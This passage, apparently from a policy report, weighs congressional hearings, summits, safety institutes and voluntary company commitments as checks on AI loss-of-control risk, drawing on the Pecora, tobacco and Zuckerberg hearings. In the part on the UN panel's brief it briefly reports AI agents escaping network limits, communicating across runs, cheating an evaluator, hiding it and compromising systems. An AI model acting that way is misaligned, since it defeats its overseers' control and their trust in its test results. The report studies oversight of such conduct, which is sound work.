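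Of these studies, this one is the most relevant to whether warnings about AI change minds. It suggests that a committee could give weight to a charge that people would otherwise ignore, and that a hearing backed by both parties would persuade more people than one run only by critics. But "some political observers" are a poor substitute for a named scientist or an insider such as Jacob Coxon, so expert warnings may have an effect that the experiment could not detect.

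The effect of a hearing also depends on its target. A president needs public support to govern, but Kriner and Schickler later wrote in The Conversation's *Will the House impeachment inquiry of President Donald Trump ultimately have any effect?* that reputational damage might not matter to a historically unpopular president like Trump. An AI company can be unpopular and still sell its products if customers find them useful.

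### Support and salience

Public opinion puts pressure on legislators only if people care enough about an issue for it to affect their vote. Support is the share of people who favour a measure, and salience is how high they rank it among the issues that decide their vote. Max Tegmark's figure of 95 per cent for child safety referred only to support.

The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 voters want AI executives to testify under oath and 20 do not. If one in 40 supporters would change their vote over the issue, the member could gain two votes by backing a hearing. If one in five opponents would do so, perhaps because they work in the industry, the member could lose four. Siding with the majority would then lose the member two votes overall. A poll that measures only whether people favour a hearing cannot show this. Its wording may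 also affect the answer, since in the experiment just described, changing only the source moved approval by several points.

Evidence from elections suggests that voters notice speeches more than laws. Ju Yeon Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* measures grandstanding in about 12,800 hearings of the House of Representatives between 1997 and 2016. It defines grandstanding as praising or denouncing somebody, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question meant to embarrass the witness. Park had 169 online workers compare 3,000 paragraphs in pairs and pick the one in each pair that sounded more like grandstanding. A computer model trained on their choices then scored more than a million statements from 0 to 100. On paragraphs it had not seen, its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.70.

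Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, then compared each member with the same member in other terms. Each extra point on the scale was associated with 0.07 percentage points more of the vote at the next election. A member's score typically changes by around four points from term to term, which corresponds to about 0.3 percentage points of the vote. A member's effectiveness at passing laws made no detectable difference to the vote, but business and other organised donors gave more to effective lawmakers and ignored the speeches.

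The reward appeared only in hearings where many members spoke. Park used the number of speakers as a sign of how much attention the subject was getting. Panel surveys from 2010 to 2014 suggested that the extra votes came from people who had not previously supported the member, rather than from higher turnout among existing supporters. If safe members simply felt freer to make speeches, grandstanding would also go with a higher vote at the *previous* election, and Park found that it did not. But results were mixed once she allowed each member's vote to follow its own trend over time, and she describes the findings as correlational.

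If the link is real, it is a plausible cause of displacement. A member may win votes by confronting an AI executive in a crowded hearing but gets no visible reward for the slow work of passing a law on AI testing. High salience would make the hearing more attractive without necessarily making the law more likely.

Park found that members grandstand more when their party is in the minority, especially when the other party also holds the White House. Her explanation is that members who can't pass laws make speeches instead. Committee chairs scored about four points lower on grandstanding than other members. *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in those about solutions or how to carry them out. A hearing on why a model escaped its test will therefore probably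 attract more grandstanding than one on a draft rule for testing, even though the facts of the escape are what members most need to learn.

### When companies testify

Studies of company testimony mostly use share prices. An event study estimates how much a share would have moved without the event, given how the market moved that day, and treats the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the event. If a share that normally follows the market rises by 1.5 per cent on a day when the market rises by 1 per cent, the estimated effect is 0.5 percentage points.

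Ridge, Ingram and colleagues found in *Market reactions to non‐market strategy* that a company's shares did better than expected around the time it testified to Congress. They studied Fortune 500 companies that testified between 2004 and 2014, according to the University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds*. Investors reacted more favourably when the witness was a chief executive or someone of similar rank and spoke at length. The effect was also stronger when the company faced a high risk of regulation and the questioner's tone was negative, according to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019).

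The researchers think investors see an invitation to testify as a sign of political influence, which is a reason to doubt that a hostile hearing will discipline a company. However, *A source of new information?* found the opposite result for 99 listed companies that testified at 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. Their shares fell, even though investors usually knew about the hearing in advance. The studies cover different periods and samples, and a company invited to comment on a bill is in a very different position from one accused of wrongdoing.

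Daily share prices reduce the selection problem, because a scandal that broke weeks earlier should already be in the price, but they don't remove it if other news arrives on the same day. More importantly, share prices measure expected profit, not conduct. A share might rise because the chief executive made a safety problem sound under control, whether or not it was. None of these studies covers what companies did afterwards, such as whether they recalled a product or changed a test, which would be the most important thing to know about an AI developer.

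Brookings' *How the House should investigate the Trump administration* draws on a list of the 100 most important federal investigations between 1945 and 2012. The House conducted 31 of them, and the author judged that only five of those had very significant effects. An ordinary hearing would presumably be less likely to have such effects, since these 31 were chosen for their importance.

### From agencies to AI companies

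Feinstein leaves open whether agencies improve because of the threat of legislation, embarrassment or a change of staff. If the cause is the threat of legislation, these results overstate the effect a hearing would have on OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on Congress far less than agencies do. If it is embarrassment, the results should apply better to companies. A staff director told Ban and Hill that "Things aren't prioritized without public attention", and the same is probably true of a large company whose safety team competes with product teams for computing power.

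Improper payments are also an unusually favourable subject, because Congress had told agencies what it wanted and the law required them to audit their payments and publish the error rate. AI companies have no comparable duty to count how often their models exceed their limits, and Anthropic did not give that number when members of Congress asked for it. Without such a count, a committee cannot tell a year later whether its hearing made any difference. A small reporting requirement might therefore make hearings more useful than calling more witnesses would.

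The improvement in the payments study was also slow. In the version that tracks each year separately, rates were still above their earlier level in the year after the hearing and fell over the next three years. A slow improvement is still useful at an agency that sends out the same benefits every year, but a frontier developer will have replaced its models several times by then.

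## Earlier hearings of company chiefs: banks, tobacco and Facebook

A few hearings can change an industry without much effect on an average taken over thousands. The Senate's 1933 investigation of Wall Street was probably one of them. The questioning of tobacco executives in 1994 and of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 became almost as famous, but Congress took another fifteen years to regulate tobacco, and Zuckerberg's testimony led to no general privacy law.

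### Pecora gets the records

The Senate authorised its banking committee to investigate share trading in March 1932, two and a half years after the stock market crash. At first, executives repeatedly refused to hand over bank records and witnesses easily evaded questions, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*. Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, told the senators that "The Exchange is a perfect institution", according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*.

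In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, to write its final report. He thought the investigation was far too narrow and persuaded the senators to reopen it. According to the Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025), he delivered subpoenas to banks by hand, waited with his staff while the banks gathered the documents, and copied records through the night. He scheduled a hearing only when this research had turned up important facts.

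Charles Mitchell, chairman of National City Bank, testified in late February. His bank had lent money to Cuban sugar producers who could not repay. In 1927 the bank issued $50 million in new shares and, without telling investors, passed the money to a sister company, which used it to buy control of the sugar businesses.

The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's hearing transcript, *Stock Exchange Practices* (1933), shows Pecora using a document to test an answer. Mitchell would admit only that the loans were bad as short-term loans. Pecora then read out a resolution from January 1927, in which the sister company's directors excluded the sugar investment from the profits that their managers would share. He suggested that the directors did this because they knew the loans were bad. Mitchell replied that an earlier management had made the loans, so the current managers should neither gain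 nor lose by them. He called Pecora's inference reasonable but said it "does not happen to be the proper one". Mitchell did not confess, but anyone in the room could now judge his explanation against the resolution.

A 1923 memo, described in *When Washington Took On Wall Street* (Brinkley, 2010), was harder to explain away. In it, the bank's own staff warned that Peru was careless about its obligations. The bank later sold customers $90 million of Peruvian bonds, which collapsed. Mitchell also admitted that he had sold shares to a family member at a loss to avoid income tax. He resigned shortly afterwards. Prosecutors charged him with tax evasion, and he was acquitted but still paid a $1 million penalty.

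J. P. Morgan Jr., the most famous banker in the country, testified in May and June. His lawyer had resisted opening the firm's books until the Senate passed a resolution to open them. Pecora showed that Morgan had paid no American income tax for 1931 or 1932. This was legal, because the crash had wiped out the partners' taxable income, but it caused an uproar. According to Tax Notes' *Pecora Hearings Spark Tax Morality, Tax Reform Debate* (2003), legislators responded by adding limits on the deduction of losses to a bill already before Congress.

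### A hearing, a bank panic and a new president

Much larger laws followed. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to register new securities and inform investors. The Glass-Steagall Act of 16 June 1933, which became law less than four months after Mitchell's testimony, separated ordinary banking from investment banking and created federal deposit insurance. The Securities Exchange Act of 6 June 1934 set up the Securities and Exchange Commission to supervise the markets.

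Michael Perino, Pecora's biographer, gives him a large share of the credit. In The Politic's *An Interview with Michael Perino*, he says that an earlier version of Glass-Steagall failed in the Senate a few weeks before Pecora took over, and that a more radical version passed easily after the hearings. But much else had changed in between. By the time Mitchell left the stand, 38 states had shut their banks entirely, and Franklin Roosevelt became president days later.

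In *Why no Glass-Steagall II?* (2013), the economist Eichengreen thinks the severity of the Depression explains the reforms. Pecora had examined only one commercial bank before Glass-Steagall passed, and the public paid more attention to Mitchell's taxes than to his bank's conflicts of interest. None of the testimony concerned deposit insurance. Eichengreen also compares 1933 with 2010, when bankers testified and the public was, he thinks, almost as angry, but Congress passed a much weaker law. By then the government had prevented a second Depression, and much of the urgency had gone.

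The reforms had been proposed before Pecora's appointment. In June 1932, seven months earlier, the Democratic Party (1932) promised in its election platform to make sellers of securities disclose more and to separate investment banking from commercial banking. When Roosevelt asked Congress for a securities law, Time called the request "true to his Party platform".

Eichengreen is convincing on deposit insurance. Maues, in *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*, reports that the public strongly supported it after the bank closures, and the closures are enough to explain it. Perino's case is stronger on the securities laws, because the Peruvian bonds were a plain example of a seller keeping a warning from buyers. The Democrats would probably have passed some securities law anyway, but Pecora made it harder for bankers to resist a strict one. Perino's chapter on the New Deal, summarised in Legal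 History Blog's *Perino on Financial Reform in the New Deal* (2012), notes that early proposals met little effective opposition, while lobbyists often weakened later ones as the crisis receded. An investigation that began a year later might therefore have uncovered the same facts but had less effect.

The hearings may also have done some harm. Papers Past's *Financial Purge*, a newspaper report from early 1933, describes a view on Wall Street that Mitchell's exposure had worsened the banking situation more than the bank closures in Michigan and other states. Bankers had a motive to blame the investigator, but news of misconduct at a leading bank could plausibly have frightened depositors during a panic. A committee would take a similar risk if it publicly questioned an AI company about a security flaw the company had not yet repaired.

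### Seven sworn beliefs

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified by invitation before a House health subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. They took an oath, according to *Nicotine and Tobacco*, PBS Frontline's transcript of the session. Three weeks earlier David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had told the same subcommittee that companies might be controlling the nicotine in cigarettes to keep smokers addicted.

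Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked the executives one by one, "Do you believe nicotine is not addictive?" The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) reproduces the answers. William Campbell of Philip Morris said, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." Five others gave much the same reply. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said that cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction because they did not intoxicate. Wyden said time was short and took this answer as a no.

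Marty Meehan, a congressman and former prosecutor, sent the Justice Department a memo asking for a criminal investigation. Wyden's wording helped the witnesses. According to Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, investigators considered perjury charges but gave up because it is difficult to prosecute anyone for a "belief". They then looked at other possible crimes, including false statements to the FDA. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Makers Denounce Suit as Official Hypocrisy* (1999) reported that the department dropped the inquiry in September 1999, after five years and a single conviction, of a small California company for a misdemeanour.

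Wyden could have asked a factual question that would have been more dangerous for the executives, such as whether any scientist or lawyer at the company had ever concluded in writing that nicotine was addictive. He was the one who introduced the word "belief" in questioning the tobacco chiefs, whereas Jensen Huang of Nvidia introduced it himself in his 2026 testimony.

### Where the tobacco documents came from

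The subcommittee had little evidence to contradict the witnesses. Kessler had given it several patents and an unpublished Philip Morris study in which rats gave themselves nicotine. Campbell replied that the company had not used the patents to raise nicotine levels and that the study did not show addiction. Members did get the executives to promise to hand over their internal research. Johnston resisted, citing trade secrets, until he was threatened with a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994).

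The decisive papers came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies. He had secretly copied 4,000 pages. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Truth or Fiction, citing a 1996 newspaper article, reports that internal documents contradicting the testimony emerged within days of the hearing, and that all seven chiefs had left the industry by 1996.

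Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993, could explain such papers. He had been secretly helping the FDA. In November 1995, testifying in a lawsuit over the cost of treating smokers in Mississippi, he said that his former chief executive had lied to Congress.

State lawsuits uncovered far more than Congress had. Judges in Minnesota and Florida ruled that the tobacco companies could not use lawyer-client confidentiality to hide apparent crime or fraud, and millions of documents became public. "Minnesota saved us a lot of time," one federal investigator told Bergman and Zill. In 1998 the companies settled with the states for $246 billion. This process had begun before the hearing. In 1992 a federal judge ordered the release of secret industry papers, which led prosecutors in Brooklyn to open an investigation.

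The heads of five tobacco companies testified to the House in January 1998, by which time all seven men from the 1994 hearing had left their posts. The new chiefs acknowledged the health risks of smoking under oath, for the first time according to Nautilus. Their predecessors had taken the same oath, but by 1998 everyone in the room could read the companies' files, and Liggett, one of the original seven companies, had broken with the others.

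Waxman opened the 1994 hearing by promising a new relationship between Congress and the industry, but seven months later the Republicans won the House. Thomas Bliley, who represented a tobacco-growing district in Virginia and had defended the companies at the hearing, became chair of the full committee. The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that those powers did not cover tobacco. Congress gave the agency authority over tobacco in 2009.

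The hearing put the seven denials on record, on television and under oath, so the leaked memo contradicted sworn testimony as well as revealing a secret. The hearing also prompted the federal criminal investigation, although that came to almost nothing. Leaked papers and court orders did much more than the hearing to bring about the settlement.

### Zuckerberg before Congress

In March 2018 the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified at a joint hearing of two Senate committees on 10 April and before a House committee the next day.

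Shesgreen (2018), in *Six takeaways from Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony on data breaches*, counted 44 senators and five hours of questioning, or less than seven minutes for each senator, including the replies. The questions were mostly tough and the answers often ambiguous. Axios reporters, quoted by HackerNoon (2018), thought most of the senators did not understand how Facebook worked, so Zuckerberg could keep to the basics. Some questions were better, such as Senator Maria Cantwell's on whether European privacy rules should apply in the United States. Zuckerberg replied, without saying yes, that everyone in the world deserved good privacy protection (CNN's *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal* (2018)).

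Members sent written questions to make up for the lack of time at the hearings. Facebook wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee that it had received more than 2,000 of them from the Senate and House committees. But when Sam Altman first testified five years later, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

In 2018, unlike with banking in 1933, Congress had no privacy bill close to passage and no emergency that forced it to agree on one. The European Union had adopted its privacy rules in 2016, two years before the scandal, and they took effect the month after Zuckerberg's testimony.

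### An empty chair in London

Legislators outside the United States tried to question Zuckerberg together. On 31 October 2018 the chairs of a British and a Canadian committee invited him to London for a session of an "international grand committee" on disinformation. In their letter, published by the UK Parliament (2018), they told him that nobody had ever held such a joint hearing and that Facebook's users in other countries needed a way to hold him accountable.

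Committee chairs from Australia, Argentina and Ireland added their names within a week. Zuckerberg declined, saying he could not be in London (DCMS Committee's *Mark Zuckerberg ‘not able' to attend unprecedented international joint hearing in London* (2018)). The committee then offered him a video link, and Brazil, Latvia and Singapore joined the call for him to give evidence (UK Parliament's *Brazil, Singapore and Latvia join 5 other Parliaments* (2018)). He did not take up that offer either.

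On 27 November, legislators from nine countries with a combined population of 447 million sat opposite an empty seat with Zuckerberg's name on it. Bob Zimmer, the Canadian chair, called his absence an "offence to all of us in this room", according to HuffPost UK's *British Politicians Mock Mark Zuckerberg With Empty Chair At Fake News Inquiry* (2018). Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president, answered questions instead.

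The most interesting material again came from a lawsuit. Damian Collins, the British chair, had obtained internal Facebook documents from a case brought by Six4Three, an app developer. EU DisinfoLab's *Facebook* reports that he used them to suggest that Facebook had known of suspicious Russian activity on its platform as early as 2014. Facebook said this had been a false alarm. Collins needed the documents for this exchange, but he did not need Zuckerberg to take part.

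The members also signed a declaration on how to govern the internet (Mayhew (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg empty chaired at first grand committee on ‘fake news’*), but it was not binding. The Grand Committee had combined public questioning with international co-operation at very little cost. It found that nine parliaments together had no more legal power over Zuckerberg in California than any one of them had alone. The US Congress, which did have that power, was not among the nine.

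For AI, a joint committee could be more useful for sharing evidence than for summoning chief executives. A British committee could question Google DeepMind's staff in London, and an American one could subpoena OpenAI's records. Each could publish what the other needed to compare the companies' accounts. Confidentiality rules would limit this, and each country's legislators would still have to pass their own laws.

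### Conditions for an effective hearing

| | Wall Street, 1933 | Tobacco, 1994 | Facebook in Congress, 2018 | Grand Committee, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chief testify? | Yes, under subpoena | Yes, by invitation | Yes, voluntarily | No |
| Company records in hand | Many | Few | Apparently few | Some, from a lawsuit |
| Main questioner | One lawyer, for days | Members in turn | 44 senators in turn, then House members | Legislators from nine countries |
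| Was a legislature ready to act? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time to a major federal law | Under four months | Fifteen years | None after five years | Does not apply |

The strongest evidence that preparation matters comes from the Senate's investigation of Wall Street, which failed for eleven months and then succeeded on the same subject with many of the same senators. The banking crisis may also have helped, since it deepened just as Pecora arrived. But Pecora still needed preparation to find the 1927 resolution, and more than a senator's five minutes to question Mitchell about the sugar loans. A committee that wanted to know why OpenAI kept testing after its security systems flagged suspicious activity could likewise let a staff lawyer question the executive at length.

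Perino and Eichengreen disagree about how narrow the questions should be. Perino thinks Pecora succeeded because he examined single transactions in which particular bankers cheated particular customers, while the commission that investigated the 2008 crisis preferred to discuss broad economic forces. Eichengreen thinks a focus on a few wrongdoers weakens the case for reforming the whole system. A committee questioning AI executives would face the same choice. It could make the Hugging Face break-in vivid by tracing who ignored which alert, but viewers might conclude that one company had been careless. Members would have to ask its competitors the same questions to show that the problem was wider.

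Political support helped Pecora at least as much as his technique did. The committee's Republican chairman and his Democratic successor both backed him, and Roosevelt met him repeatedly and suggested calling Morgan to testify. Their support made the hearings more effective but less impartial, and one historian quoted by Tax Notes called Pecora "one-quarter demagogic inquisitor". The next Congress could hire a similar investigator, but it will not have a president who wants the laws.

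### A harm that has not happened yet

These hearings are a biased sample, because people remember hearings that involved a famous witness or a scandal, or led to a major reform. Hardly anyone remembers the senators' first eleven months in 1932. A government that expects a hearing like Pecora's will probably be disappointed. The small average effects found in statistical studies are a safer guide to what a hearing is likely to achieve.

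These hearings also dealt with harm that had already happened, whereas a hearing on catastrophic loss of control of AI would have no victims to call. Thousands of banks had failed before Pecora questioned anyone. He could call Edgar Brown, an investor who had lost everything after National City's brokers persuaded him to exchange $225,000 in government bonds for shares. Waxman could say that cigarettes killed more than 400,000 Americans a year.

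Company documents may also reveal less about AI than they did about tobacco. The tobacco companies had studied nicotine for decades, so the files Williams copied contained the truth. An AI company may not know that its safety work has failed, as Daniel Kokotajlo warned, and then its files would contain no equivalent of the 1963 memo. The best substitutes are records of smaller failures, such as test logs, security alerts and objections from staff, but these may not last. Wigand testified that Brown & Williamson edited damaging passages out of documents and shipped others abroad, out of reach of an American subpoena. Logs are easier to delete than paper, and a company might delete them just to save storage, so it is important to demand their preservation early, as the state attorneys general did with OpenAI.

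## Summits, scientific panels and safety institutes

A committee cannot compel witnesses or documents from abroad, so it depends on co-operation between governments. Since 2023 governments have met often about AI and agreed on many texts, but it is harder to find a company or state that changed its conduct as a result. Without such changes, the texts do little to address loss of control.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

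Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together, but did not commit to any limits. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release.

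Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul six months later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, reports that the Seoul Declaration called for safety, innovation and inclusivity, and that China did not sign it. Twenty companies, three of them Chinese, eventually signed a separate set of promises, which mattered more than the declaration. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company undertook to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. This is the strongest promise from any of the summits, although each company chooses its own thresholds.

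France named the third meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Its statement was about open, inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

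India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, as they had the one at Bletchley. The New Delhi declaration left everything voluntary and was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI rather than catastrophic risk, which had been the main subject at Bletchley.

### The scientific reports

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. A draft appeared at the Seoul summit, the first full edition just before the 2025 Paris summit, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), just before the New Delhi summit. Experts nominated by about 30 governments advise on it. A small government without AI specialists can use the report's references to quickly find independent studies of whether companies keep their safety promises.

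In theory, a shared assessment could persuade a government that it is in a trust dilemma, in which it would rather hold back than race if others held back too. There is little sign yet that this report has done so. When several governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris in November 2026, they listed five earlier efforts that had prepared the way for it. The list included the G7 and the UN Security Council but not the report or Bletchley. The omission is weak evidence, since officials may have read the report without mentioning it.

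In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss the subject. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can assess evidence but cannot order companies to produce it, and the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions.

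The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered the OpenAI incident. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July, communicated across runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The brief came out about two months after OpenAI's first disclosure, which is fast for an international body and much faster than a yearly report. A government that distrusts both OpenAI and Washington may find a UN panel's account easier to accept.

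### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In 2024 they formed an international network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China, the other leading AI power alongside the United States, is not a member.

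The network's joint tests have mainly compared testing methods. In the first, in late 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. A round in 2025 tested AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. These tests did not decide whether a company could release a model, but the work is necessary because two governments cannot check a limit on dangerous capabilities if their specialists test the same model and get different results.

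The British and American institutes went further late in 2024, when they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Companies had newly agreed to let government specialists examine an unreleased product, which is probably the clearest change in conduct that the early meetings helped bring about. But participation was voluntary, and the institutes could not stop a release.

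The institutes' names and aims have changed since. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

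People worried about catastrophe may welcome the British change, which arguably narrowed the institute's work to the worst risks. The network's new name is more ambiguous, since a government can measure AI to restrain it or to sell it. The AI Security Institute writes that both trust in AI and its adoption depend on understanding why systems behave as they do. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, the network had just finished its first guidance on best practice, about two years after it was founded. Developers had replaced their leading models several times in those two years.

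The British institute's access to American models proved fragile in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, on the grounds that they were American companies, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain could do little but wait because, although its testing institute is the best known in the world, it has hardly any frontier developers of its own apart from Google DeepMind.

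Two days after that report, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise to share information on the risks of advanced models and good practice in testing them. They promise only to explore joint tests and staff exchanges.

### Did companies keep their promises?

The summits relied heavily on voluntary commitments, and researchers have scored two important sets of them. In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven companies, and nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

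They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. That made 480 combinations of company and item. For each one, two researchers separately judged whether material the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept the promise. The whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 items (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

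The worst results were for the promise to secure model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The first figure fits the other scores, but the second is too high to be right. The promise had three items, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. The five that scored above zero earned at most two points each, which is at most 10 points together, or 21 per cent.

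A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because it may protect its weights well but keep its methods secret so that thieves can't use the information. Other scores are too generous. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, yet they received full marks for the promise to label such content. Those marks covered four of the 30 items and equalled Apple's total score.

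The promises were also hard to interpret. The two scorers agreed at first in 76 per cent of cases, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. About half of the final scores were positive, so the scorers would have agreed about half the time by chance. When trained researchers with a written rubric disagree on about a quarter of cases, a company can easily claim to have kept its word.

We cannot tell from the study whether the promises changed anything, because it has no comparison with what the companies would have done otherwise. All 16 published their models' capabilities, but they had good reason to do that anyway, to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreements that gave the American institute direct access to their models. That result looks more like an effect of the early diplomacy, since there had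 to be an institute to sign the agreements.

The Seoul promises have fared no better. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published the safety framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it governs that process.

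Scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Their more serious finding is that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its promises, and a threshold that outsiders cannot identify will not stop a release.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models whose safety it could not assure in advance. Both changes are consistent with a race, in which restraint puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its competitors show none. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which describes the same pressure, rates several kinds of AI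 governance on six dimensions. It rates voluntary commitments as failing on four and strained on the other two, which makes them the weakest institutional design in its sample. One reason is that companies do not have to justify their safety decisions before any forum.

A public hearing could make executives answer for their companies' safety promises, at least for a day, even though no law enforces those promises. A committee could choose a threshold from one company's framework and ask the chief executive under oath what the latest test found and who decided that the result was acceptable.

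Technology companies made a new set of promises on 29 September 2026, in an accord signed by President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to have strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

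The auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. But the public learns nothing from a report that goes to a company's board unless the board releases it. Wang and colleagues suggested that, six months after making a promise, companies publish an account of what they have done. For this accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

### Évian and Chapel Hill

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind briefed the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, at Évian in France. According to TechRound, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to surpass people in most domains within one to two years, while Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought it would take three to five. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

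The three men then disagreed about what governments should do. Amodei wanted the United States and its democratic allies to set standards together and isolate adversaries such as China. Hassabis proposed an international body, supported by the leading companies, that would set technical standards and update them every quarter. Altman favoured broad access to AI and warned against concentrating power in a few hands. They differed on strategy as much as on safety, and Amodei's plan would be hard to reconcile with early steps that need Chinese co-operation. The summit produced no specific framework.

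Technology ministers from the G20, which includes China, India and Russia as well as the G7 countries, discussed AI at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September. Before the meeting, the United States, which hosted it, said it would press members not to establish any new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada signalled that it wanted to balance innovation and public safety, Stan reported.

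The ministers agreed on a text the next day. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 members had joined the consensus. Their "Carolina principles" call on governments to fund research, help bring discoveries to market and encourage trusted adoption. The principles recommend using existing sector rules where suitable and adding new ones only for "novel considerations".

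Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave drone deliveries as an example of something novel, because nobody had designed aviation rules with them in mind. A government could also describe AI models that escape their test environments as novel, so the text leaves room for regulation. But it does not call for regulation, and a government that wants no new rules can cite it just as easily. G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

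### Loss of control returns to the agenda

Less than three weeks after Chapel Hill, another group of governments asked for much of what Washington had opposed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission. They call for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability. That last idea resembles an if-then commitment in which states agree in advance to meet but decide later what would trigger the meeting.

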